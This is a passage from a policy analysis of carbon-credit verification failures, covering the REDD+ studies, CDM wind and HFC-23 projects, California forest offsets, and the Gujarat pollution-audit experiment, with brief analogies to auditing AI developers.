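Verra rejected both studies. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, it mainly objects that the controls matched the projects on physical features such as slope and distance to towns, but not on forest type, farming practices or access to markets. Some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and two projects had only one control area each. Verra also argues that 24 projects cannot represent the whole registry.

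Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sits on a Verra advisory group, made a more detailed case in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Their best example is project 934, which is in dense rainforest. Three of its four control areas were mostly savanna, and none lay in a logging concession, although the project's purpose was to stop a concession from becoming active. They also objected that the only rainforest control was more than 600 kilometres away, but the developer's own reference area was at least as distant.

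Distance matters less if deforestation in the control followed the same path as in the project area before the project started. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* defends the method on this ground. Mitchard and colleagues therefore applied two stricter tests of the match, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. When they removed a single filter from the procedure, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. These reversals are the strongest evidence against relying on the result for any single project.

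The two sides also disagree about the satellite data, which miss some deforestation and report some that never happened. West and co-authors replied in the *Science* article that they had used the same data for projects and controls. But equal errors on both sides still shrink the difference between them:

**measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)**

In wet tropical forest, the satellite data detect 83% of deforestation and wrongly flag 0.2% of stable forest, so the study would understate the projects' benefit by 17%. For drier parts of Africa, Mitchard and colleagues use a detection rate of 19% and a false-positive rate of 8%, which raises the understatement to 89%. If the study's African average were corrected by that much, the projects would have saved more forest than their developers predicted would be lost without them, so the correction is probably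 too large for those sites.

The critics also found two calculation errors. The 2023 study had compared its results with the developers' forecasts instead of the smaller number of credits Verra had issued, 65 million. It had also used the wrong deforestation totals to convert hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors raises the supported share of credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about 90% unsupported under this method. The critics' objections to the data and the matching are reasons to distrust this estimate of the supported share, but they do not establish a higher one.

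Verra prefers a study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, who compared 40 projects with thousands of small, similar plots of forest. They found that deforestation in the projects' first five years was 47% lower than in the comparison plots. They found reductions at 11 of the 12 Brazilian projects, while West's team had found them at four. West and colleagues answer that the average effect is similar in size to their own estimates for Peru and Africa, and still much smaller than developers had claimed.

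That answer is convincing, because Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues did not compare their results with the official baselines. Suppose a project cuts deforestation from 0.4% a year to 0.2%, but its baseline was 1%. It has halved deforestation but received four times as many credits as it should have.

In a later article, *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) accept that results like theirs depend on the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. They reject Verra's claim that developers' baselines draw on local knowledge, saying that almost all come from satellite images alone. In an earlier check of nine projects, the best forecasting model scored 11.7% out of a possible 100% at reproducing past deforestation.

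Inflated baselines were therefore common among these projects, though nobody knows how large the error typically was. We can't infer it from Kariba's 57%, because Verra compared that project's forecast with its reference area without testing whether the reference area was a fair choice.

### Choosing among acceptable baselines

Verra warns that researchers can pick whichever synthetic control gives the most convenient result. Developers can do the same with their baselines.

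Picking the highest permitted baseline produces an overestimate even if the rules are unbiased. Suppose a methodology permits seven baselines with independent, random errors that have a standard deviation of 30%. The seven are correct on average, but the highest will be about 40% too high. The error in the credits will be even larger. Developers lose this advantage if an independent party sets the baseline or analysts update it from control plots. An AI company has a similar advantage if it can choose the comparison group for a study of its model's added risk.

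An auditor could counter the bias by asking how many other baselines the rules allowed and how favourable the developer's choice is compared with them. An auditor who checks only whether the rules permit the chosen baseline will approve even the most favourable one.

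## Indian wind farms, HFC-23 plants and the additionality test

The Kariba dispute was about how much forest the project had saved. A wind farm's benefit is easier to calculate, because a meter records the electricity it generates and a standard factor converts that into the emissions avoided at other power plants. It is harder to determine whether the wind farm is additional, meaning that it would not have been built without revenue from carbon credits.

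The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) had to settle this question for thousands of projects. Governments created it under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries. Companies in those countries could exceed their limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries, so a credit for a project that would have gone ahead anyway raised global emissions. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) expect the CDM, the world's largest offset programme, to have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030.

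### The investment and barrier tests

Most developers used an investment test. They calculated the project's internal rate of return, r, which is the discount rate at which its future earnings are worth exactly what it cost to build:

**construction cost = sum over all years t of (net earnings in year t) / (1 + r)^t**

They then compared r with a benchmark, supposedly the lowest return an investor would accept. If r was below the benchmark without credits and above it with them, the credits had apparently made the project worth investing in. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the rules only required developers to make the comparison without credits, although many also made it with them.

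A hypothetical wind farm costs $100 million and earns $9.5 million a year for 20 years. Its return is 7.1%, below the 8% benchmark that nearly all Chinese wind projects used. Credits worth $2 million a year raise the return to 9.7%, so the project passes the additionality test. But if the developer privately expects to earn $10.5 million a year, the true return without credits is 8.4%, and the developer would have built the wind farm anyway. The project passed because the developer understated yearly earnings by about a tenth.

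An auditor can check the price of the turbines against a contract, but it is much harder to check a forecast of electricity tariffs or find out what return the owners would really accept. Some developers said they had prepared one investment analysis for the CDM and another for their lenders, and the CDM did not ask developers to confirm that their information was true. The rules did require developers to show what happened if an important input changed. In a random sample of 30 projects, no developer changed two inputs at once, and nearly all dismissed even a 10% change as implausible, although a 10% rise in earnings is enough to reverse the result in the example.

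Documentation improved, but the problem remained. Fewer than half of the developers in a 2007 sample disclosed detailed inputs, compared with over 80% in the sample that Cames and colleagues examined. Auditors also became more thorough. Yet many Chinese wind projects reported returns that only just cleared the 8% benchmark once credits were included. This could have an innocent explanation, since developers may never apply if a project misses the benchmark even with credits. But about 70 projects with returns of 4–6% before credits assumed credit prices as high as €17, when the median was €10, and at €10 they would have missed the benchmark. This suggests that developers chose inputs to get the result they wanted, though it doesn't prove that the projects were not additional.

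Developers could instead use the barrier test if they claimed that something other than low profits stood in the way, such as unfamiliar technology or a lack of finance. Every investment faces some barrier, so the claim was easy to make and hard to disprove. Developers also had to show that credits would overcome the barrier, but many did not explain how. If a developer cited the risk of sandstorms, for instance, an auditor would need to know why the income from credits was enough to make that risk acceptable.

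In late 2009 the CDM's Executive Board, which made the final decision on each project, told developers to express barriers as costs where they could and include them in the investment test. The share of projects relying on barriers alone fell from about 24% to 1–2%. The instruction removed some of the vaguest arguments, but the investment test still depended on what the developer chose to disclose.

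### Wind farms that did not need the credits

Calel and colleagues tested additionality without using the developer's figures. They compared each Indian wind farm in the CDM with farms that started up in the same state and year without credits. If the CDM farm was at least as large, as windy and as close to the grid, it should have been at least as profitable. Since someone had built the other farm without credits, someone would very likely have built the CDM farm without them too. The researchers call such CDM farms "blatantly inframarginal", meaning that they obviously did not need the subsidy.

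One of them is a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat, completed in 2011. That year, another developer finished a farm without credits at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari farm had a capacity of only 7.5 megawatts, its site was expected to yield about 5% less power per megawatt, and its grid connection was three miles longer.

The researchers had data on 1,346 wind farms, 476 of them in the CDM. They found that 257 of the 476 (54%) were blatantly inframarginal. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If companies used all those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by about 28 million tonnes.

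The researchers describe 52% as a minimum, because a farm can be non-additional even if it has no worse neighbour to show it. This holds only if the farms with credits did not have higher costs that are missing from the data. When the researchers required the comparison farm to be worse by a factor of 1.2 on all three measures, the number of credits classed as non-additional fell from 27 million to 16 million, which is about 30% of all credits. When they compared only farms in the same village and year, 13% of the CDM farms still counted as non-additional, although few villages had farms both with and without credits.

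The study's best evidence against hidden costs comes from about 200 approved projects with no matching completed wind farm. If developers had abandoned these projects as unprofitable, few should look like obviously good investments, and only 6.8% did. The finding that many farms did not need credits therefore seems well supported, but the exact share is less certain.

The CDM also did worse than chance at screening out blatantly inframarginal farms. The researchers simulated lotteries that awarded the same number of registrations at random, and in 996 of every 1,000, these farms received fewer credits than they did in reality. The Indian authority that screened applications wanted projects that would contribute most to the country's development. This favoured large farms in windy places, which were the least likely to need help. According to a 2008 diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks,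 the authority took the developer "at his word" on additionality.

The developers hired and paid the auditors, who then endorsed practically every application that the host country had approved. The Executive Board approved over 95% of the applications it received, making about five decisions per working day. It had little time to question a spreadsheet and no independent source of information.

An auditor with one project's documents could not have known whether the developer needed the credits, but a regulator with a list of wind farms, a grid map and weather data could have spotted many of the doubtful cases. The result barely changed when Calel and colleagues compared each farm only with those completed in the previous 12 months, so a regulator could have made the comparison without waiting years.

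### The rest of the CDM

Calel and colleagues calculate that the CDM would have allowed 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions if all of it had performed as badly as Indian wind power. They chose Indian wind because experts expected the CDM to work well there, which would make the estimate conservative. But the CDM also covered factories and landfills, whose operators had very different reasons to cut emissions, so the result for wind farms may not apply to them.

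In a study for the European Commission, Cames and colleagues rated how likely each of these types was to deliver additional reductions without overstating them. The Commission released the study in April 2017, according to Carbon Market Watch (2017).

| Project type | Projects | Potential credits, 2013–2020 | Likelihood of sound credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 2,010 | 1,669 million | Low |
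| Wind power | 2,362 | 1,397 million | Low |
| Waste heat recovery and fuel switching | 373 | 454 million | Low |
| Cookstoves and efficient lighting | 81 | 6 million | Low |
| Biomass power, landfill gas and coal mine methane | 709 | 495 million | Medium |
| Adipic acid plants (nylon) | 4 | 257 million | Medium |
| HFC-23, old rules | 5 | 191 million | Medium |
| HFC-23, new rules | 14 | 184 million | High |
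| Nitric acid plants (fertiliser) | 97 | 175 million | High |

In total, 85% of the projects and 73% of the potential credits had a low likelihood of being sound. These ratings apply to project types rather than individual projects, so every wind farm counts as "low", including any that needed the money from credits. The 85% is therefore not the share of projects found to be bad, though people often read it that way.

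Hydropower and wind account for 87% of the credits rated low, so the result depends mostly on one argument about power plants. Credits raised a wind farm's return by only two to three percentage points. Differences in tariffs, wind and interest rates could easily affect the return more, so auditors had to look for a small effect among larger uncertainties. Not everyone agrees that the effect was small. Cames and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Liu, which found that the CDM did more than twice as much to spread wind power in China as technology costs and industrial policy did.

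Auditors will face a similar problem when an AI developer claims that releasing a model makes no difference at the margin. The developer knows more than the auditor, and the release's effect may be small compared with everything else that is changing.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

The CDM's HFC-23 projects had the opposite problem. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. A factory can capture the gas, measure it and burn it. Burning it costs money and earns almost nothing apart from credits, and no plant in a developing country had equipment to burn it before the CDM. Cames and colleagues therefore consider these projects very likely to be additional.

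The trouble was the price. HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that the CDM counted one tonne as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Buyers paid around $140,000 for the destruction of a single tonne, about 70 times what it cost to burn, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. The number of credits depended on two things that the factory controlled:

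**credits ≈ tonnes of refrigerant × share of waste gas × 11,700**

The table applies these prices to an invented plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and burns all its waste gas.

| Waste gas per tonne of refrigerant | HFC-23 burned | Credits | Income from credits | Cost of burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 tonnes | 117,000 | $1.4 million | $20,000 |
| 3% | 30 tonnes | 351,000 | $4.2 million | $60,000 |

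An engineer who improved the process and cut the waste from 3% to 1% would cost this plant about $2.8 million a year.

The figures for real plants were similar. In the Chinese city of Quzhou, an incinerator that cost $5 million was expected to earn about $500 million in credits, according to a 2006 *New York Times* report quoted in SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*. Michael Wara of Stanford University calculated that in some years companies earned more than twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant. "You're not in the coolant business anymore, you're in the carbon business," he says in a textbook published by Macmillan. Indian producers reported a similar ratio of credit income to refrigerant income, according to Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011).

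### How the factories responded

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this. They excluded plants that started commercial operation after 2001, so nobody could build a new factory just to burn its waste, and they limited how much refrigerant production could earn credits. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that several plants produced exactly the eligible amount each year, though their output had been lower or more variable before they could earn credits (EIA, 2010). Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that some plants also generated significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it.

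The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related Kyoto scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three projects removed the safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels. The gases were HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at two of the plants, output of the main products did not rise to match, so higher demand for those products does not explain the increase.

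Much of this evidence depends on the work of Lambert Schneider, who also co-wrote the Russian study and reviewed the report by Cames and colleagues. The net effect is also disputed. Some economists have argued that factories lost at least as many legitimate credits to cautious baselines as they gained in excess ones. Cames and colleagues were not persuaded, because the argument assumes that some plants would have made more refrigerant without the CDM. But they accept that nobody knows how many excess credits the old rules produced.

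An auditor could have measured every tonne of burned gas correctly and still approved these credits, because the additionality test covered only whether the factory would have burned the gas without credits, not whether it would have produced so much of it. A stricter or more independent auditor would have confirmed the same tonnes, whereas with the wind farms even a strict auditor lacked the information to judge the claim. An AI certificate could create the same incentive as the gas credits if it rewarded developers for the number of dangerous behaviours they removed, since developers also influence how many there are to begin with.

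### What regulators changed

In February 2007 Wara told Marketplace (*Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak*) that HFC-23 credits were giving one industry many times what it would cost to upgrade its factories. The Swiss group Noe21 asked for a review of the rules the same year, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, was still defending the rules in 2010. Mongabay reported in November 2011 that the CDM had proposed cutting the allowable credits by two-thirds.

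The new rules set the baseline at 1% waste gas and tightened the limit on eligible refrigerant. The hypothetical plant would now get no more than 117,000 credits even if its waste rose to 3%, so producing the extra gas would no longer be profitable. Cames and colleagues expect the new rules to give factories fewer credits than their emission cuts warrant, which would benefit the climate.

By the end of 2013, the 19 HFC-23 projects had received 516 million credits, all under the old rules. That was 36% of all credits issued under the CDM. Projects could keep the old rules until their current crediting period ended, and by January 2016 the CDM had issued no credits under the new ones.

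By then, credit prices were so low that factories that depended on credits had little reason to keep burning the gas. China started paying for its destruction through a separate programme, which also covered plants outside the CDM. Cames and colleagues considered the new rules sound but still recommended removing HFC-23 from the CDM. Governments could require factories to burn the gas or help them pay for the equipment, but as long as credits were available, governments had a reason to do neither. Cames and colleagues also wanted to exclude new wind farms, because they doubted that the investment test could identify the farms that needed credits. They made an exception for countries where costs or a lack of technical knowledge still held wind farms back.

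## California's forest offsets and the buffer pool

California's carbon credit programme is a good test of whether stricter supervision of auditors is enough. The state's cap covers about 75% of its greenhouse gas emissions. Companies under the cap must hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can use carbon credits in place of a limited number of allowances. A worthless credit therefore lets total emissions exceed the legal limit. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), writes the methodologies, which it calls protocols, and decides whether to issue credits.

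### The rules for auditors

CARB accredits auditing firms and individual auditors. It has rules on conflicts of interest between auditors and developers, and it makes developers change auditors periodically. A registry reviews the auditor's report before CARB makes the final decision. Developers still hire and pay the auditors, as they do at Verra.

CARB can also invalidate credits after issuing them, for example if the developer received credits for the same reductions under another scheme. Companies that bought the credits may then have to replace them. Verra had no such power over the buyers of Kariba credits, so the excess credits they had retired stayed valid.

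The California Air Resources Board (CARB) normally has eight years to invalidate a credit, but only three if a different auditing firm checks the project again and CARB accepts the result. An industry group argued in CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* that credits are worth more when less of this period remains. Developers therefore have a financial reason to pay for a second check.

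But the second firm could hire the same people who had done the first audit. In the California Air Resources Board's (CARB's) *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026), staff proposed requiring an entirely different team. They also proposed starting the eight-year invalidation period when CARB issues the credits instead of at the end of the reporting period. Forest projects can delay an audit for up to six years, so much of the invalidation period may be over before the credits exist. Another amendment changes the conflict-of-interest rules for forest projects to help auditing firms hire and keep people with the right expertise, which may weaken the safeguards slightly. According to CARB's *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments* (2026), its board approved the amendments in May 2026, and the agency was to send them to the state's Office of Administrative Law on 14 July.

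### Credits for ordinary forests

All these rules are meant to catch auditors who make mistakes or favour their clients, but *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found a problem in the methodology itself.

More than 80% of California's credits come from forests, and most of those go to landowners who promise to manage existing forest so that it stores more carbon. The forests can be almost anywhere in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska. A landowner whose forest already holds more carbon than the regional average receives a large batch of credits at the start:

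**upfront credits per acre ≈ carbon in the forest today − average carbon in the baseline over 100 years**

The baseline is how much carbon the landowner says logging would have left in the forest without the credits. CARB doesn't let the baseline fall below the regional average, which it calls "common practice". This is stricter than some voluntary schemes, where owners can claim that they would have cut down everything. But in 89% of the projects the baseline was within 5% of common practice, and one developer's documents describe using an optimisation program to get as close as possible. The number of credits therefore depended mostly on CARB's averages.

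CARB calculates the averages from the US Forest Service's survey plots, which it groups into large regions and broad forest types. In the Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, it combined three areas with very different conifer forests. The wettest holds an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, and the others hold 120.6 and 100.6. CARB's common-practice average for the whole region is 121.8 tonnes.

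An ordinary forest in the wet area thus exceeds common practice by 28.7 tonnes per acre. Before deductions, the owner of 10,000 such acres could receive 287,000 credits, worth $3.9 million at the study's price of $13.67 per credit. The owner must keep the carbon in place for a century, but this restriction benefits the climate only if the owner would otherwise have logged the forest down to a level typical of drier land. Projects in this region cluster in the wet area.

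The worst case was CAR1183, a New Mexico project whose forest was mostly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The rules allowed the developer to register it as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which CARB had set common practice at zero. The project received 4.4 million upfront credits, worth about $60 million at the same price. It should have received none, because it held less carbon than the average for forests of the same species.

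To estimate the total error, Badgley and colleagues worked out each project's forest type from its tree species. They then recalculated common practice using only survey plots of the same type in the same region. They had enough data for 65 projects with 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of all credits CARB had issued by September 2020. A few projects had received too few credits, but overall the projects had received 30.0 million too many, or 29.4% of their upfront credits. The excess credits were worth about $410 million. The uncertainty range is 20.1% to 37.8%, partly because some places have few survey plots. In one part of Alaska, CARB had issued over 9.5 million credits based on just 79 plots.

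This estimate is stronger than most in the offset literature because it uses the same federal survey data as CARB and does not require guessing what each owner would have done. But it does not show that the other 70% of the credits were sound, because it still assumes that every owner would have logged down to the corrected average, and some might not have logged at all.

The auditors don't seem to have made the error. When Badgley and colleagues applied CARB's formula to the project documents, they reproduced the official credit numbers almost exactly (R² = 0.9998). A new independent auditor who correctly applied the faulty rule would have arrived at the same numbers, and CARB could hardly invalidate credits because a developer had used CARB's own averages. Badgley and colleagues warn that "actors who need only follow the rules" can exploit such faults.

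In its 2026 staff report, CARB defends the programme in general terms, saying that it uses "robust yet conservative quantification methods" and that its credits are real, additional and permanent. That doesn't answer the objection that a wet forest needs a different average from a dry one. A better defence is that standard averages prevent developers from making up their own baselines, as many did under the CDM, though developers can still look for forests that exceed the average.

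CARB raised the New Mexico figure from zero to 8.74 tonnes in 2015, though it had let the earlier project use the old figure. State law now requires CARB to update all its methodologies by January 2029 to reflect the best available science, but the 2026 amendments leave them unchanged. Badgley and colleagues suggest finer averages, a deduction to account for developers choosing favourable sites, and regular evaluations by people with no financial stake in the programme.

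### How the buffer pool sets its premiums

California law requires credits to be permanent, which CARB interprets as lasting at least 100 years. The buffer pool, a shared reserve of unsold credits, is supposed to guarantee this. If a fire or disease kills trees, the developer surveys the damage and an auditor checks the survey. CARB then cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project received. Any credit in the pool can cover any kind of loss.

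Each project contributes roughly 9–19% of its credits to the buffer pool, depending on its risks. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022), Badgley, Cullenward and colleagues compared these contributions with actual and possible losses. By January 2022, developers had contributed 31.0 million credits.

| Risk over 100 years | Contribution per project | Share of all contributions | Estimated losses |
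|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% | 5.7–6.8 million credits by the end of 2021 |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% | 4.7–9.1 million in future, from one disease |
| Wind, ice, floods and other disasters | 3% | 18% | No estimate |
| Bankruptcy, excess logging and similar risks | 1–9% | 44% | No estimate |

Fire losses in the programme's first ten years equal 95–114% of the credits developers had contributed to the buffer pool to cover a century of fires. CARB had confirmed losses of 1.1 million credits from fires in 2015 and 2018. The researchers estimated losses for four projects that burned in 2020 and 2021 from satellite maps of tree deaths. Two of the projects had no map, so the researchers used one of an earlier fire in similar forest. Their estimates were probably cautious. They calculated losses of 4.3–5.5 million tonnes for three of the projects, while The Climate Trust estimated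 6.8 million.

The disease figures are less certain because they describe losses that may never happen. They cover sudden oak death, an infection that kills tanoak trees on the coasts of California and Oregon. Twenty projects contain tanoak. The lowest estimate assumes that half of the tanoak dies in the ten cooler projects and none dies in the other ten. The highest assumes that 80% dies in all twenty. Even the losses in the lowest estimate would use up 82% of the buffer pool contributions for all diseases and insects.

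The pool is also smaller relative to the risk than the percentages suggest. Developers contribute a share of the credits they receive, but the pool also has to cover losses of carbon that never earned credits. For example, a forest with 150 tonnes of carbon per acre, where common practice is 120, would earn 30 credits per acre and contribute about 5. A fire that released a fifth of the carbon would take 30 credits per acre from the pool, six times the contribution. In a sample of 74 projects, developers had contributed 16.8% of their upfront credits, equal to only 4.5% of the carbon in the forests.

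The researchers found no analysis justifying the contribution rates. The rate for fire risk is the same in upstate New York as in the arid West, and the rates don't account for a warming climate. The design omits drought, whose threat to forests scientists did not yet fully understand when CARB wrote the rules.

### Why more projects may not make the pool safer

Pooling works when only a few projects need to draw on the pool at the same time. Suppose that 100 equal projects each contribute 15% of their credits, and that each has a 10% chance of losing all its carbon within the century. The pool runs out if more than 15 projects lose their carbon. If the losses are independent, the chance of this is about 4%.

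Now suppose the century is equally likely to be mild, with a 2% risk for every project, or hot, with an 18% risk for every project. The average risk is still 10%, but the pool is much less safe.

| Number of projects | Chance the pool runs out, independent losses | Chance the pool runs out, shared climate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | About 50% |

A larger buffer pool is safer if projects' losses are independent, but not if the projects share a climate, because a hot century will almost certainly exhaust a large pool. Basing contributions on old data is a separate problem. If each project's true risk were 20%, a 15% contribution would be too low on average, even if losses were independent.

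California's pool seems to have both problems. More than 80% of the estimated fire losses came from two fire seasons, 2020 and 2021, when fires burned projects hundreds of miles apart. The disease risk is concentrated too, partly because the faulty averages brought in forests that are all vulnerable to the same disease. Tanoak forests in the Southern Cascades hold about three times as much carbon per acre as ponderosa pine, so an average that mixes the two makes tanoak profitable to enrol. One project there, ACR189, was about half tanoak, and about half of its credits were excess.

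The Climate Trust argued that new projects in places less prone to fire, such as coastal Alaska, could strengthen the pool. Geographical spread would help against regional fires. But new projects also bring their own risks over a hundred years, so they strengthen the pool only if they contribute more credits than they are expected to lose. Otherwise, the pool would be covering older projects' losses with credits it needs for the new projects' own losses.

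### Losses and rule changes since the study

The losses have continued. In 2023, a project on the Colville Reservation in Washington State reported a net loss of carbon for the third time in a row (Badgley, 2023, *Nearly a third of California's forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke*). An auditor had verified the report. CARB used the audit to determine how many credits to cancel, but auditors have no influence over how many the pool should hold.

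Much of the evidence against the pool comes from one non-profit, CarbonPlan, whose researchers worked on the buffer pool study and published the later updates. The state's own figures support part of that evidence. Badgley (2024) noted in *California's shrinking buffer pool* that CARB's quarterly reports showed the pool shrinking by more than 3.4 million credits and then by another 0.97 million.

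*California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) estimated that by September 2025 wildfire had used up almost 40% of the buffer pool, twice the share set aside for a century of fires. The pool has not failed, since CARB still reported 28.3 million credits in it, which can cover losses of any kind. But that number left out the Lionshead Fire, which burned through a project in Oregon in 2020. Including it would make the pool about 10% smaller. The rules required a verified estimate of the loss within 23 months, but after five years none had been made public. CARB and the registry had told CarbonPlan that the developer reported the loss properly and that technical reasons prevented publication.

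The 2026 amendments extend the 23-month deadline to 30 months. CARB wants to give owners more time to account for burnt timber they salvage, and some owners had complained that they could not reach burnt land safely. However, the official size of the pool will be out of date for longer. The amendments also state explicitly that carbon stored in salvaged wood products must be deducted from a loss, so that the pool does not cover it. They do not raise the contribution rates, which are part of the methodology that CARB has until 2029 to update. They confirm that forests owned by Alaska Native corporations receive the rating for public or tribal land, which has the lowest contribution for financial risks.

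In the most useful change, CARB will now retire one allowance from the following year's budget for each credit a company uses, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. If the credit turns out to be worthless, the company has still emitted an extra tonne, but the state will allow one tonne less the next year. Bad credits will therefore no longer raise total emissions under the cap, even if every auditor misses the problem. The change doesn't undo the effect of credits that companies have already used, or protect voluntary buyers of California credits, whose climate claims still depend on the carbon staying in the forest.

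## Verification designs that reduced false reporting

Stricter supervision of auditors would not have fixed California's forest credits, because the auditors correctly applied a faulty rule. It should help more where auditors report false numbers, though the best evidence on that comes from factories in India, not from carbon credits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its dirtier factories since 1996, when its High Court ordered them. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, as carbon project developers do.

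The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

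In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 plants subject to such audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

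In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

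Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the rounded results for all pollutants combined.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat measurements within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

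Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters properly for the day, which could explain part of the gap but not the pattern in the airborne dust readings. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit (75% to 100% of it). The repeat measurements put only 19% there and 59% above the limit, but they also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. That would be expected if auditors invented readings, because they had no reason to make them especially low. Some of this continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

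In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The within-firm difference supports Coglianese and Giles's view that auditors shade their reports to keep clients. It is less informative about their other mechanism, unconscious bias, because auditors who make up readings know they are doing so.

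Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall and attributes it to both air and water pollutants. In the original results, nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

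Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because a truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it, and the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

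### What nobody can separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay from a common fund and repeat measurements together. Their sample was too small to test each part alone, so it is not known how much each contributed to the 80% reduction.

There is some weaker evidence on two of them, the accuracy bonus and repeat measurements. The bonus started a year after the rest, and reported pollution at plants in the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus probably helped, but there was no comparison group without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Repeat measurements also seem to matter on their own. Firms that recently had a reading checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

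Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a better-paid auditor can hand the extra money back. Repeat measurements do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and random assignment isn't much help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. If they are right, copying one part may achieve much less than the experiment did, which is a reason for caution about proposals to pool the funding of AI audits without also paying someone to repeat some of the tests.

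Gujarat adopted only part of the experiment's design. In January 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and set their fees in advance. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions it found practical. The 80% figure therefore can't be applied to the statewide scheme, which lacks repeat measurements. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but made no changes.

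The national rules India has since issued for environmental auditors also assign audits at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs repeat audits by regulators and a common fund for fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

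Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and that the lower pollution was worth about $7,300 per plant, though they call both estimates tentative. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

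### Continuous monitors and automatic fines

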